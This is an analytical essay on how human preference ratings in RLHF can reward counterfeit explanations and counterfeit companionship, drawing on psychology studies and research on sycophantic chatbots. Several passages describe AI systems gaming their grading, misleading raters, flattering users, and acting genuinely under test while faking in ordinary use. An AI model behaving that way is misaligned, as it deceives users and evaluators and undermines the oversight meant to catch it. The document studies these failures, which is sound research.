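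The proposal also assumes that value is a sum over features, and that the developer either knows what the rater believes or has a substitute rich enough to represent those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a capable AI model's internal representations. One version of the model would represent what actually happened, and another would imitate the rater's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or because it comes from an earlier, less capable stage of training. They say the most speculative part of the plan is making the imitation miss what the rater misses, and they leave the experiments to others.

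Even exact knowledge of a rater's beliefs may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of the two outcomes. A learner could assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and still fit every choice. When Lang and colleagues gave the learner the simulated rater's true beliefs, the learner found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, one of which they attributed to luck.

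### What approval selects

Even when raters reject most counterfeits, half or more of what they approve can be counterfeit if counterfeits far outnumber genuine outputs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model produces 1,000 candidate outputs, of which 20 are genuine, 200 are convincing counterfeits, and the rest are so bad that everyone rejects them. If the raters approve all the genuine outputs and catch 90% of the counterfeits, 20 counterfeits get through, so half of the approved outputs are counterfeit. If they catch only 70%, 60 get through and three quarters of the approved outputs are counterfeit.

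In general, if g is the share of candidates that are genuine, f the share that are counterfeit and d the probability that raters detect a counterfeit, then

$$\text{counterfeit share of approved examples} = \frac{f(1-d)}{g + f(1-d)}$$

When doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results are false alarms for the same reason. Raters would have to catch almost 99% of the counterfeits here to keep them to a tenth of the approved examples.

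If fallible raters catch a constant share of counterfeits, repeated rounds of rating and training can make counterfeits rare among the approved examples. If developers train the model to produce outputs like the approved ones, genuine outputs and counterfeits will be equally common in the next batch. Raters who still catch 90% of the counterfeits will cut them to about 9% of the approved examples, and a further round will leave about 1%.

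But the catch rate is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose that 180 of the original 200 counterfeits were crude ones that raters always catch, and the other 20 were subtle ones that they never catch. The first round still leaves 20 counterfeits among 40 approved examples, but these are all subtle, so further rounds remove none of them. If raters also slightly prefer the subtle counterfeits, approving all of them but only 80% of the genuine outputs, counterfeits will outnumber genuine outputs by about nine to one after ten rounds.

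A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, calls this adverse selection. Training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation gradually becomes sophisticated. The average catch rate that a developer could measure today is therefore a poor predictor of the eventual outcome. The outcome depends more on whether some kind of counterfeit exists that the raters can't detect, and whether the model ever happens to produce it.

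### When faking is cheaper

Counterfeits were ten times as common as genuine outputs in that example. In practice their relative numbers depend partly on how hard each is to produce. Let V be the value of approval to whoever seeks it, c_g the cost of producing the genuine article and c_f the cost of the counterfeit. Assume that the genuine article always wins approval and that a detected counterfeit earns nothing. Being genuine then yields V − c_g, while faking yields (1 − d)V − c_f on average. Faking pays better when

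$$(1-d)V - c_f > V - c_g, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d < \frac{c_g - c_f}{V}$$

If approval is worth 10, a genuine article costs 6 and a counterfeit costs 1, then counterfeiting is more profitable when raters catch fewer than half of the counterfeits. The genuine article always nets 4, while a counterfeit nets 6 on average when the detection probability is 0.3 and 2 when it is 0.7.

If the maker of a detected fake also loses 10 points, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Without that penalty, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7 if raters reject a fifth of the genuine articles, as they might if they have become suspicious.

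A language model has no expenses, so "cost" needs a different definition here. In best-of-N selection, an output is cheap if it appears often among the candidates. In full RLHF, which penalizes drift from the starting model, a behaviour is cheap if the model can reach it with little change. Under these definitions, the condition describes which behaviour training favours without requiring anyone to calculate anything.

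Genuine friendship between people takes years of attention and sometimes a drive across town at night, whereas a kind message takes a minute. People usually avoid mistaking one for the other because they judge their friends on much more than messages. A rater who compares two chatbot replies has only the messages to judge, so d is close to zero for a reply that merely sounds caring.

A present-day chatbot may be unable to provide real concern. If so, its only alternative to counterfeit concern is a reply that doesn't try to sound caring, and the counterfeit is worthwhile whenever (1 − d)V is greater than c_f. With the same numbers, raters would have to catch 90% of the counterfeits before faking concern stopped being worthwhile.

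There is less incentive to fake explanations. A good answer to the boy's question might take some effort, because the explainer has to find out what he already knows. But a model trained on many physics books can describe scattering about as easily as it can attribute the sky's color to the sea. If the good explanation takes 3 units of effort and the sea answer takes 1, faking is worthwhile only when raters catch fewer than a fifth of such answers. A physics teacher would catch nearly all of them, though she might be slower to reject an answer that said only "Rayleigh scattering".

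### Lemons and easy measures

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed in "The Market for 'Lemons'" that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Owners of used cars know whether their car is a lemon (a bad car that looks fine), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, so buyers lower their offers and more owners withdraw.

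In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price of 1, only cars of quality 1 or less come to market. Their average quality is 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

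The makers of companion chatbots may face a similar market. A company that spends heavily on making its product good for people over several years can't charge more for it if customers can't see the difference. Raters are in some ways worse placed than Akerlof's buyers, who know that lemons exist and pay less as a result. An annotator who approves a counterfeit may never learn of it and loses nothing. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, which make the seller's reward depend on how the car performs after the sale. Hindsight feedback similarly makes a rating depend on an answer's consequences.

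*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) extended this kind of worry to society as a whole. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on developing RLHF, expected machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure", and he thought the result could be a slow-rolling catastrophe. One of his contrasts is between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge, which is very close to the difference between a pseudo-explanation and a good one. Trial and error works well on whatever produces a clear signal, so progress on measurable goals gradually outpaces progress on goals nobody can measure.

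People have always had this problem on a smaller scale. A participant in the LessWrong dialogue recalls deciding, at the age of 20, to read as many pages a day as possible, then noticing that he was drifting towards lighter books. Schools and companies also notice, though often late, when a target has stopped serving its purpose. This is a reason to doubt that every bad measure leads to disaster. Christiano's argument gives the direction of the pressure, but how far things go depends on how quickly people can see that a measure has failed, which is hard when the measure is their own impression.

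Christiano gave a more urgent warning in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported his view that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he also said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

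The cost condition has a single detection probability, but a system that can recognize a test faces two. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of counterfeits in a careful test, users catch 10% in ordinary use, and faking is profitable when the chance of detection is below 50%. The most profitable policy is then to supply the genuine article in the test and the counterfeit everywhere else. Better tests would make the test results look excellent without changing what users get, unless the system couldn't tell the two situations apart.

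In an interview that month, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano did expect better graders to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for the tricks models use to score well without doing the task. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Friendship and explanation require much less than controlling a superintelligence, since counterfeits of them can do harm without one, but they depend on the same graders.

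### Counterfeits that have to last

So far the counterfeit has taken less effort than the genuine good, but this may reverse if it has to survive for years. Lying is harder to keep up than reporting what happened, because a liar has to remember what he said. Clara, who writes to the woman every week for money, spends as much time on her letters as Ruth does. If she also has to visit and lend money when things go wrong, the friendship takes her as much effort as it takes Ruth, and probably feels like more. Then c_g − c_f is zero or negative, and faking has no advantage at any detection rate. This may be a large part of why most long friendships between people are genuine.

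Repeated checks also raise the chance of detection. Suppose that each new question about the sky has an independent 10% chance of exposing the sea answer, and that the rater approves the answer only if no question exposes it. After seven questions, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, just over the threshold in the example where approval was worth 10. Someone defending the sea answer would also have to invent a new explanation for the blue sky over each desert, which scattering already explains.

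So the objection is strong for explanations, as long as somebody asks the further questions and the ratings reflect the answers. If an annotator labels an explanation after one reading, the label won't reflect the test that the boy will fail next week.

It is weaker for companionship, because software can be consistent with little effort. A chatbot that stores its conversations can easily mention the father's illness every week for ten years. The checks aren't independent either. If the woman can't tell from a message whether anyone cares about her, 500 more messages of the same kind won't help much. She would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the companion does when being kind requires it, or the company that runs it, to give something up. Chatbots seldom face that choice in the conversations that people rate. It might arise when the kindest reply is to suggest that she log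 off and phone her friend, but a company that counts every continued chat as a success would label that reply a failure.

### What a model knows before anyone rates it

Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has already learned these concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels about false friends, advice columns about flatterers and teachers' complaints about pupils who repeat phrases they don't understand. A model that can explain what is wrong with a false friend hardly needs raters to teach it the difference between a false friend and a real one. This is a good objection to the claim that models learn what friendship is from ratings, but it doesn't settle whether the reward then favours friendship or its counterfeit.

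In the LessWrong dialogue, the participant who defends the pessimistic view grants that a model would probably develop something like the human concept of happiness without any labels. But he thinks that training on ratings would direct its behaviour towards its concept of the rating process instead, because the model gets more reward by pursuing high ratings whenever they conflict with happiness during training.

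The other participant doubts that the switch would be complete, because some of what raters reward really is good. Early in training, a model does not yet represent in detail how the ratings are produced, so it might first learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people", and these might continue to influence it. He acknowledges the difficulty that the model would have to generalize far enough to learn the rule but not so far that it starts to predict the raters. The pessimist concedes that a model actually aimed at the ordinary human concept might turn out all right.

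The RLHF objective allows a rough calculation of how much the earlier learning protects. If training finds the best possible policy under that objective, the probability of each answer y to a prompt x is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first factor is what the starting model would have done, which reflects everything it learned from human writing. The second is the effect of the ratings, which grows as β, the weight of the penalty for drift, shrinks.

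The hundred raters preferred the sea answer by 75 to 25, which put it 1.1 points ahead of the scattering answer. If the starting model has learned the correct physics and is a thousand times more likely to give the scattering answer, training on these ratings with β = 1 reduces that advantage to about 333 to 1, and the boy will almost certainly get the correct answer. With β = 0.1, the sea answer ends up ahead by about 60 to 1. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.16. So the model's earlier learning can outweigh mistaken ratings, but only if the developers set β high enough.

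The formula also shows when the objection fully succeeds. If raters have no preference between the two answers, the scores are equal, and the model's thousand-to-one odds in favor of the truth stay the same however hard the developers optimize. If raters even slightly favor the truth, optimization raises those odds. Optimization can override earlier learning only where the ratings favor the counterfeit.

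A reward model's knowledge of physics offers less protection against raters' mistakes than it might seem to, because the best predictor of their votes also predicts those mistakes. That knowledge might still help on questions no rater has seen, if the reward model has learned from other examples that people usually prefer the truth. But some training experiments have produced models that mislead their raters.

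Earlier learning also helps less with friendship than with explanation. A model that has learned about light from books can give the boy a true account, which is most of what he needs from it. It can also learn from books how to describe a good friend and write exactly what one would write. But Ruth's letters and Clara's are equally good examples to learn from, and reading all of them does not by itself make the reader fond of anyone.

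## Laboratory studies of people judging explanations and learning

The boy who heard that the sky reflects the sea felt the matter was settled. Trout and Nguyen argued that such feelings can mislead people, but these feelings distort training only if they mislead many raters in the same direction. Psychologists have tested this by asking people how well they understand something, or how good a lesson or explanation was, and comparing their answers with test scores or the known quality of the explanation.

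### How well people know what they know

In "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect, describes their procedure. Participants (16 graduate students in the first experiment) learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's account. Participants rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain.

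People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. So a rater's sense of whether he could follow a recipe is probably more reliable than his sense of whether he knows why the sauce thickens. Researchers have found this illusion of knowledge in expert adults as well as novices.

Part of the illusion may come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about mechanism. A developer could therefore easily correct some of the error by asking raters whether they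 could explain each step instead of whether the answer made sense to them.

It is less clear that this would change which answer they prefer. In the three preregistered studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people more modest in general, whereas the usual account of the illusion is that it shows them the gaps in what they know about that particular thing. If explaining lowers a rater's scores for the sea answer and the scattering answer by one point each, the rater's preference stays the same. The exercise improves the labels only if it lowers the scores of pseudo-explanations more than those of good explanations.

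### Lessons that feel better than they teach

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found that Harvard students felt they learned more from the teaching method that led to lower test scores. The study randomly divided 149 students in two physics courses between two rooms. In one room, small groups struggled with sample problems before the instructor showed them the solution. In the other, the instructor solved the same problems in a polished lecture while the students filled in the answers. The rooms swapped methods at the next class, so every student experienced both. The slides and handouts were identical, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen these materials.

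Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to lift an average student above about two thirds of a comparable group. Yet they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. They had apparently mistaken the effort of learning for a sign that they weren't learning. The tests came straight after class, so they don't measure how much students remembered later.

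Deslauriers and colleagues attributed much of the gap to fluency, or how smoothly a lesson seems to flow. Shana Carpenter and colleagues had isolated this factor in "Appearances Can Be Deceiving" (2013). Students watched a short video in which a lecturer explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version she spoke smoothly and looked at the camera, and in the other she stumbled and read from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about half of the material, and those who saw the halting one about a quarter, but both groups remembered about a quarter.

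Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the same pattern, and Witherby and Carpenter (2022) concluded that fluency in online lectures can bias students' judgments of both their learning and the instructor. But when Carpenter used a 22-minute lecture, students rated the fluent instructor higher without being more confident overall about what they had learned. The effect on confidence may be weaker in lessons of realistic length.

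A developer could use the physics students' feelings as labels for training an AI tutor. The developer would pair one student's rating of a lecture with another student's rating of an active class, and mark the lesson with the higher rating as chosen. If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, the lecture would be chosen in about 65% of these comparisons. The best-fitting reward model would then score the lecture ln(0.654/0.346) ≈ 0.64 points higher. If the developer compared test scores instead, the active class would be chosen about 63% of the time and score 0.52 points higher.

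Optimization would magnify this error. If β, the weight of the penalty for drift, is 1, a tutor that starts out equally likely to lecture or to set problems will end up lecturing about 1.9 times as often as it sets problems. If β is 0.1, it will lecture nearly 600 times as often, even though people preferred problems in a third of the comparisons.

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used a design very similar to that of the Harvard study with 146 second-year medical students in Texas. The students again learned more in the active sessions, by 0.27 standard deviations. But this time they also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, a gap the same size as Harvard's but in the opposite direction.

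| Students | Active class wins on felt learning | Its lead in reward | Active class wins on test scores | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Harvard | 35% | −0.64 | 63% | +0.52 |
| Medicine, Texas | 65% | +0.64 | 58% | +0.31 |

Labels from the medical school would have rewarded the better lesson. A reward model trained on equal numbers of votes from both places, with no way to distinguish the two kinds of class, would have learned no preference.

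Nobody has tested why the two groups differed. The medical students had already worked in teams in their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have struggled less. Their ratings were also less accurate than the averages suggest. Students in the upper half of the class by earlier grades felt they had learned 0.48 standard deviations more in the active session, but they scored only 0.05 higher, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain in knowledge was among students in the lower half.

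Other comparisons fall between these two. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared an active workshop with a conventional one. Students in the active workshop had greater knowledge and confidence but gave no better evaluations, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire. In survey data from *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity. The classes may also have differed in other ways.

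Students also seem to change their minds. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that evaluations rose in every Harvard course he and his colleagues converted to active learning. The preference for lectures may be mainly a first impression, which is also what most annotators record.

### Explanations with the brain in them

A student who rates a lesson is also judging her own mind, but annotators more often judge a piece of text. The best-known experiment on judgments of text is "The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations" (2008), by Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes its design. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones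 only restated it in other words. Half of each kind also mentioned the brain without adding anything to the explanation.

The 81 novices rated the explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they gave the bad explanations −0.73 when these didn't mention the brain and +0.16 when they did, so a few irrelevant words moved a circular explanation from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. The good explanations scored about 0.9 either way. The extra words did not improve neuroscience experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and they lowered the experts' ratings of the good ones. Students on a neuroscience course, despite their training, were drawn to the irrelevant material more strongly than the novices were.

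Another 2008 paper claimed that pictures of brain scans make scientific claims more convincing, but Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for this in the evidence. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested words and pictures together on 385 students. The irrelevant words again raised ratings of both good and circular explanations, but the pictures did not raise them further.

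In the 2008 study, the explanations that mentioned the brain were also longer, which could have accounted for the result. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore varied length separately, using students and paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones on the same scale. Mentioning the brain added 0.23 points and padding added 0.22.

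If a reward model learned these averages and added them up, a long, circular explanation that mentioned the brain would recover 0.45 of the 0.71 points it lost by being circular. It would still score below a short, plain, good explanation. The highest score, 1.16 points above a short, plain, bad explanation, would go to a good explanation with both padding and irrelevant neuroscience. If all the versions were among the candidates, best-of-N selection would keep that one, and the user would get a real explanation in a form that experts consider worse.

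Weisberg and colleagues also ran an experiment much like preference labelling. About 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal. They picked the good one on 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Even if all the other responses in that last condition had favoured the bad explanation, the good one would have kept a narrow majority, so a reward model fitted to these choices would still score it higher. But its lead could be as small as 0.07 points, compared with at least 0.55 when neither explanation mentioned the brain.

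Most of the drop came from the students. The Mechanical Turk workers, who are more like annotators, showed no significant difference between pairs where only the bad explanation mentioned the brain and pairs where neither did. One of them complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes". So on average, an explanation's quality mattered more than whether it mentioned the brain, and these results don't show that people can't recognize a circular explanation.

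A language model can easily satisfy other preferences of this kind. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people tend to like explanations that list more causes, and ones that give an empty label to the thing they are supposed to explain. The boy who was pleased with the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" showed the second preference.

### Rating teachers over a whole course

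Universities have used ratings to measure teaching for decades, and many have data to check them against. The best checks come from large courses split into sections, where each section has a different teacher but the same final exam. Researchers can then see whether the sections with the highest-rated teachers also get the best results.

Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined 41 studies covering 68 courses. The average correlation between instructor ratings and student achievement was 0.43, which Cohen considered strong support for the ratings. The correlation was higher when students already knew their final grades. Seeing their grades may have helped them judge how much they had learned, or good grades may have made them grateful.

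In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed this literature and came to the opposite conclusion. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published than small studies that find nothing, which inflates the average. The large studies showed little or no correlation, and Uttl and colleagues calculated that ratings accounted for at most 1% of the variation in learning. Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters* quotes their suggestion that institutions focused on learning may want to abandon the ratings as a measure of teaching effectiveness. In *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019) attributed the size of the published correlations partly to researchers' conflicts of interest.

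For labels, the disagreement is about how often the higher-rated of two teachers is also the better one. If ratings and learning both follow bell curves, this happens about 64% of the time with a correlation of 0.43, and about 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation. Dennis Clayson's review, *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, found a small average relationship, nearer to Uttl's result than to Cohen's, that shrank as the measures of learning became more objective.

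A correlation near zero is a different failure from the one at Harvard, where the worse lesson got higher ratings. Training a tutor on ratings unrelated to learning would still push it towards whatever the ratings do measure, such as smooth delivery or generous marking. Smooth delivery is harmless in itself and easy for a language model to produce. Generous marking could do more damage, because it removes the student's main way of finding out that she hasn't understood.

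### Explanations written by AI systems

In "What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know" (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a model's answer to a question, along with its explanation, and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's actual accuracy and with the confidence implied by its internal probabilities. People trusted the standard explanations too much. Longer explanations made them more confident, but the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty, people's estimates improved.

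The models in that experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which made far more mistakes than current ones. A more accurate model deserves more trust, so the same readers might be less overconfident today. But the preference for length comes from the readers, and it matches what Weisberg and colleagues found with explanations written by people. If raters reward length, training will tend to produce longer answers whether or not they are better.

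For their 2025 paper on deceptive explanations, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had a language model argue for falsehoods. Hundreds of people judged whether statements such as news headlines were true, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. A habit of careful thinking did not reliably protect them. They did better when the reason given didn't support the verdict, because they found the explanation less credible. The researchers had told the model to deceive, so the results show how people respond to deceptive explanations, not how often a model would produce them unprompted.

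The danger in both experiments was a wrong answer, but Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that correct answers can also take the place of understanding. For "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), they gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help during mathematics practice. One group had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had a version that gave hints written with teachers' advice and avoided giving the solution. A third had only their books and notes.

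With the ordinary chatbot, practice scores were 48% higher than in the group without one. On the examination that followed, which everyone took unaided, the same students scored 17% lower. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the third group in the examination. (Whether developers can train tutors directly on results like these is a separate matter.)

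The students' beliefs matter most for labelling. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better in the examination. A thumbs-up after practice would have recorded a success in both cases. Checking the practice answers would also have missed the harm that the examination revealed, since the students had handed in more correct solutions.

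*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that one reason for such mistakes is that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. The essay predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as outside information becomes easier to access. This is a reasonable guess and the Turkish students fit it, but confirming it would take repeated measurements over several years.

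### Who judges well, and what changes in training

Raters who know the subject do better in several of these studies. Neuroscience experts were not fooled by the irrelevant neuroscience, and Harvard students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning more accurately. In both cases, the expertise was in the subject being explained. A developer who hires a physicist to rate answers about the sky will probably get good labels, but the physicist may be as easily misled as anyone else by answers about the brain.

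Annotators have written guidelines and can look things up, which should make them more accurate than most of these participants, but time pressure should make them less accurate. None of these experiments measures the net effect. Weisberg and colleagues paid their online workers 20 cents for four judgments, and a developer who pays for careful work might get more careful judgments.

The explanations also stayed the same throughout each experiment. Students' ratings did not change Weisberg's circular explanations or the delivery of Carpenter's lecturer. A system in training does change in response to its ratings, and it can soon produce answers unlike any that a psychologist has tested. One mention of the frontal lobes made an explanation more satisfying, but ten might make it ridiculous, and raters would then stop rewarding such mentions. Or the system might find a kind of empty explanation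 that pleases people far more than references to the brain do, and that no experimenter has thought of writing.

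## Experiments comparing felt connection with its effects

Researchers can't test whether a conversation has given someone a friend the way a teacher can test whether a student learned from a lecture. But they can check whether people who feel supported by a chatbot then get on better with others or become less lonely, as people with good friends often do. If those people don't, ratings based only on that feeling can favour the wrong reply.

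### One conversation about a quarrel

Suppose the woman with the bad week has also quarrelled with her sister, who complains about looking after their father alone. A chatbot tells the woman that she did what was right for her, whereas a friend might have said that her sister had a point.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often chatbots take the user's side and what happens when they do. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had voted against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

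Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of the forum's quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot or a disapproving one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants also wrote to the other person, and half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

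Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". A developer who used these ratings as labels would have favoured replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to flattery and how much to disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. (Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) Also, no one established who was right in the real conflicts of the third experiment, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined quarrels have this problem only to the extent that the forum's voters were wrong.

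The biologist Shaoshuai Meng replied in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questioned the comparison with people. According to excerpts in Simanaitis's blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other, and that less sycophantic chatbots might also seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied in print that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. They had used strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and the result also held when they compared AI with online crowdworkers. They left open whether close friends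 would side with the user more or less often. This dispute affects the 49% figure but not the experiments, in which both groups received replies written by AI.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also tested a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, without being told which was which, and asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

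If the remaining votes split evenly, each of the other two versions got 22.7%. A reward model fitted to these choices, with the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three options, would score the sycophantic version ln(0.546/0.227) ≈ 0.88 points above either rival. That is larger than the 0.64-point lead lectures would have had based on the Harvard students' feelings.

### Caring words and who wrote them

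Two groups of psychologists have studied how much the effect of a caring message depends on who people think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people replies written by AI or a human and varied what they said about the source. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When everyone knew the true source, the AI and human replies did about equally well, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

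In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) showed 6,282 participants across nine studies AI-written messages and told them that the author was either a human or an AI. Participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. This difference came mainly from messages that emphasized sharing the other person's feelings and caring about them. Ratings of "human" messages also fell when participants suspected that the person had used AI. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human when given the choice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the same preference even among people who thought the AI's replies were better.

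Psychologists call this a label effect, where "label" means a notice of who wrote the message, not a label used to train a learning system. Since the words didn't change, participants must have valued something about the author, probably that someone had felt concern for them or made an effort. Ruth's letters differed from Clara's in the same way. The results show that many people want more from a caring message than the words, though they don't show that a chatbot has no concern for anyone.

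Both replies in a comparison usually come from AI, so knowing this affects annotators' choices only if it lowers one reply's score more than the other's. Suppose a caring reply would score 2 and a practical one 1.5 if people thought a human had written them. The caring reply would then win about 62% of the time. If knowing that both came from AI lowers the caring reply's score by 1 point and the practical reply's by 0.2, the caring reply wins only about 43% of the time. The finding that caring messages are marked down most suggests that this could happen, but neither group tested it with paired chatbot replies.

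Reminding people that they are talking to AI seems to do little if they already know. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect on their ratings or the chatbot's influence on them. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, slightly reduced their trust. But people who saw this warning felt just as understood and cared for, and were about as sure they were in the right, as people who saw no banner.

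Cheng and colleagues found something similar in one of their experiments with imagined quarrels. People thought more highly of a reply when they believed a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply influenced them about as much either way. So a person can know she is talking to a machine, and even distrust it a little, and still become less willing to make up with the person she quarreled with.

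### Setting the dose of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied whether people still like a friendly chatbot after a month, which one conversation can't show. They used a method from research on the inner workings of language models.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

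$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how much of v to add. A negative λ subtracts v.

Kirk and colleagues trained v on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was relationship-seeking, with features such as jokes, claims to have feelings or personal interest in the user, and the other was distant. The training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. It did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers tested five doses of v, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

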